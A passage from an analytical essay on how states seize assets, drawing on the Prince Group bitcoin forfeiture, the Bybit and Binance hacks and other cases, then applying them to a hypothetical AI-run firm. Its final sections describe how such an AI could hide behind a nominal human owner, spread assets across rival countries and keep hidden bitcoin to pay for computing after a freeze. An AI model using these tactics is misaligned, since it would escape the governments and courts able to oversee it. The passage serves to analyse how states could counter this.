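The government hasn't disclosed how it got the coins. Blockworks' *DOJ seeks forfeiture of more than $14B in bitcoin* reports that they came from unhosted wallets, so no exchange could hand them over and somebody had to know the private keys. According to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026), a hacker or an insider took the coins from LuBian, a bitcoin-mining business linked to Chen, in December 2020, when they were worth $3.5 billion. The coins didn't move again until June 2024, when someone transferred them to new wallets. A Chinese state agency has accused the United States of carrying out the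 original hack. Others have suggested a friendly hacker or a weakness in the way LuBian generated its keys.

Prosecutors could lose the case because of this secrecy. In March 2026 Chen's lawyers asked the judge to dismiss it and to make the government explain how it obtained the coins. An explanation might reveal methods that investigators want to use again. The prosecutors replied that Chen had no standing to object. Dozens of other parties were also claiming the bitcoin, including victims of terrorism who say that LuBian mined it in Iran. By then the coins had lost about $6 billion in value while the case was pending.

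The case also shows how unreliable bought protection can be. The Bureau's *How a $15 Billion Fujian Scam Empire That Preyed on Americans* (2026) reports American prosecutors' allegations that the Prince Group bribed officials for warnings of police raids and used its influence to get protection from China's Ministry of Public Security. Chen was in that ministry's custody when he returned to China.

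### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about 401,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, worth about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai. Gulf News' *Bybit sues North Korea and Lazarus Group over $1.5 billion crypto hack* explains that the hackers had compromised one of Bybit's suppliers and changed the destination of a routine transfer. The FBI blamed North Korea within five days.

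Investigators knew who had probably taken the money, and because the transactions were public, they could watch much of it move. But no company can freeze ether in a private wallet, and American police can't search a building in Pyongyang. The thieves exchanged much of the ether for bitcoin through THORChain, a service that swaps one cryptocurrency for another. Segye Ilbo's *바이낸스, 北 해킹 1조대 암호화폐 세탁 연루* reports that an international group of journalists found that about $900 million of the stolen ether had reached five accounts at Binance, the largest exchange. Binance said that it is technically impossible to block incoming deposits. But it could have frozen the accounts once the money was there, which was probably the best chance to recover it.

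Bybit (2026) reported in August, almost a year and a half after the theft, that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that exchanges and other custodians had frozen about $30.5 million more, together about 5 percent of the loss. The company also sued North Korea in Washington, where a court ordered a freeze on identified assets. Exchanges that want to do business in America have to obey such an order, but it has little effect on a North Korean official who holds the private key to stolen funds.

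In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes, and the FBI again blamed North Koreans. This time the haul included large sums in stablecoins, dollar-backed tokens that their issuers can freeze. Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million, according to The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026). Less than a month later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) put the total frozen, seized or returned at over $2.9 billion, or about 46 percent of the amount stolen.

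So authorities and their partners blocked or recovered a much larger share when the thieves held assets that a company could control. Those companies could not control the rest. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* cites an estimate that the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether soon after the attack.

### What a state needs for a successful seizure

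A seizure succeeds when the state can identify the holder, can reach the assets and is willing to accept the consequences. Chinese regulators met all three conditions with Ant. Bybit and the police could identify the likely thief but could not reach most of the money.

| Target | Could the state identify the holder? | Could it reach the assets? | Would it bear the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | Yes, from published ownership | Yes in Russia, but much less abroad | Yes |
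| Ant Group | Yes, from its prospectus | Yes, through regulators | Yes |
| Russia's reserves | Yes, at once | About half of them | Yes for a freeze, but not so far for a seizure |
| Prince Group bitcoin | Yes, if prosecutors are right about Chen | Yes, by an undisclosed method | Yes |
| Bybit's stolen ether | Probably, within five days | Only a small part | Yes |

A government can sometimes seize assets without knowing who holds them. Hindustan Times' *They Lost Their Money to Scammers* reports that American agents took $225 million in cryptocurrency that they had traced to scams, often without knowing who controlled it at the time. A gaming company later told a court that the wallets belonged to it. The agents initially needed evidence connecting the money to a crime. The owner's identity became more important later, when a court had to decide whether an innocent owner would lose the money.

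To seize assets, a government usually has to find someone who will obey its order, such as a bank or a stablecoin issuer. The FBI believes North Korea's own hackers stole the money from Bybit. If so, the people best placed to return it are protected by a hostile state that has no reason to give it back. Better tracing would not have solved this problem, though exchanges could have recovered more if they had acted faster, before the money left their accounts.

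How much disruption a state will accept depends on what it wants to do. The EU accepted lawsuits and retaliation to freeze Russia's reserves, but it has so far refused to risk Euroclear's reputation by seizing the reserves. In the seizure inequality, the disruption *D* can therefore be low enough for a freeze but too high for a seizure. The EU could stop at a freeze because it mainly wanted to keep the money from Russia, and a state that wanted to stop an AI-run firm from spending might do the same.

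### Seizing an AI-run firm

Hidden control would make it harder to identify who runs a company. If every form listed Dana as the beneficial owner, a prosecutor could still freeze Quillback's account but might think Dana was in charge and choose the wrong remedy. If the government replaced Dana, as Beijing replaced Ma, the AI would still run the company, perhaps under a new owner who trusts it more.

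An AI could also spread its assets over rival countries. Suppose its firm divides $2 trillion equally among ten countries and three of them refuse to cooperate with a seizure. Even if the other seven act together, the AI keeps $600 billion. Russia protected part of its reserves in a similar way, by holding yuan and keeping gold at home. But the AI would have no home country, so it would depend on foreign governments to leave its money alone. Any government that sheltered $200 billion could demand a larger share each year or take all of it. North Korea is a safe place for stolen money only if its government wants to protect the thieves, and Chen's experience suggests that even a well-connected owner can lose a government's protection.

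A government might shelter the AI because it wants the AI's research or the jobs at its data centres, or because it welcomes the trouble the firm causes a rival. These motives can last longer than the influence of a bribe. They also give the AI a reason to stay useful, though the government would have reason to learn to manage without it.

It is harder for a government to act against a company that people depend on, and an AI-run firm could be in a stronger position here than any of the five targets. Oil still flowed after Khodorkovsky's arrest because his engineers remained, and Alipay worked without Ma, but Quillback's hospitals rely on the AI itself. The EU's caution about Euroclear suggests that a government may settle for a freeze even when seizing the assets wouldn't be ruinous. But a freeze could also disrupt the hospitals if the firm needs its account to pay for the servers that run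 their software. Officials could let the firm pay approved bills under supervision, which would keep the hospitals open while they looked for another supplier.

Police can't arrest an AI or frighten it into revealing a private key, though they might find the key on a server. If the AI had $50 million in hidden bitcoin and spent $1 million a day on computing, the money would last 50 days after the state froze its other accounts. The AI would also need a data centre that accepted its payments, and the operators might not want to defy a court.

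A state can still reach much of an AI-run firm by freezing bank accounts, ordering stablecoin issuers to block tokens and sending officers to data centres. Copies of the AI may be abroad by then, but running them at scale takes buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity, which are much harder to hide than a private key. If police threaten to prosecute anyone who helps the AI after a freeze, many of its human staff will probably stop working for it.

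### Human targets and weak courts

The targets in these cases were all people or organisations run by people. Ma lived in China and had other businesses and a family to protect, so the regulators could expect him to cooperate. Lebedev's arrest warned other Yukos executives, and many of them left the country. An AI with no fear of prison might resist for longer, or it might surrender sooner if it expected to lose more by fighting and could continue elsewhere. The five cases give little evidence about which is more likely.

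Governments also act against wealth more readily where courts are weak. Khodorkovsky's judges seldom obstructed the prosecutors, and Ant had no realistic chance of beating China's financial regulators in court. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had given Yukos too little time to prepare its defence and had imposed disproportionate penalties. An American or European government should expect more resistance from its own courts. That resistance protects honest owners from officials who dislike their politics, but it would also give an AI's lawyers more time.

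Countries with strong courts can still freeze money quickly. The EU blocked Russia's reserves within four days of the invasion, and its courts were still hearing challenges more than four years later. Agents and companies froze some of Binance's stolen money within minutes. In both cases the authorities could hold the money while lawyers argued, which matters a great deal against an AI that needs to pay for its servers. They could do so because the evidence was unusually clear. Russia had openly invaded a neighbour, and Binance knew it hadn't authorised the transfers. An AI that makes its money from ordinary sales may never give officials such a clear reason to act.
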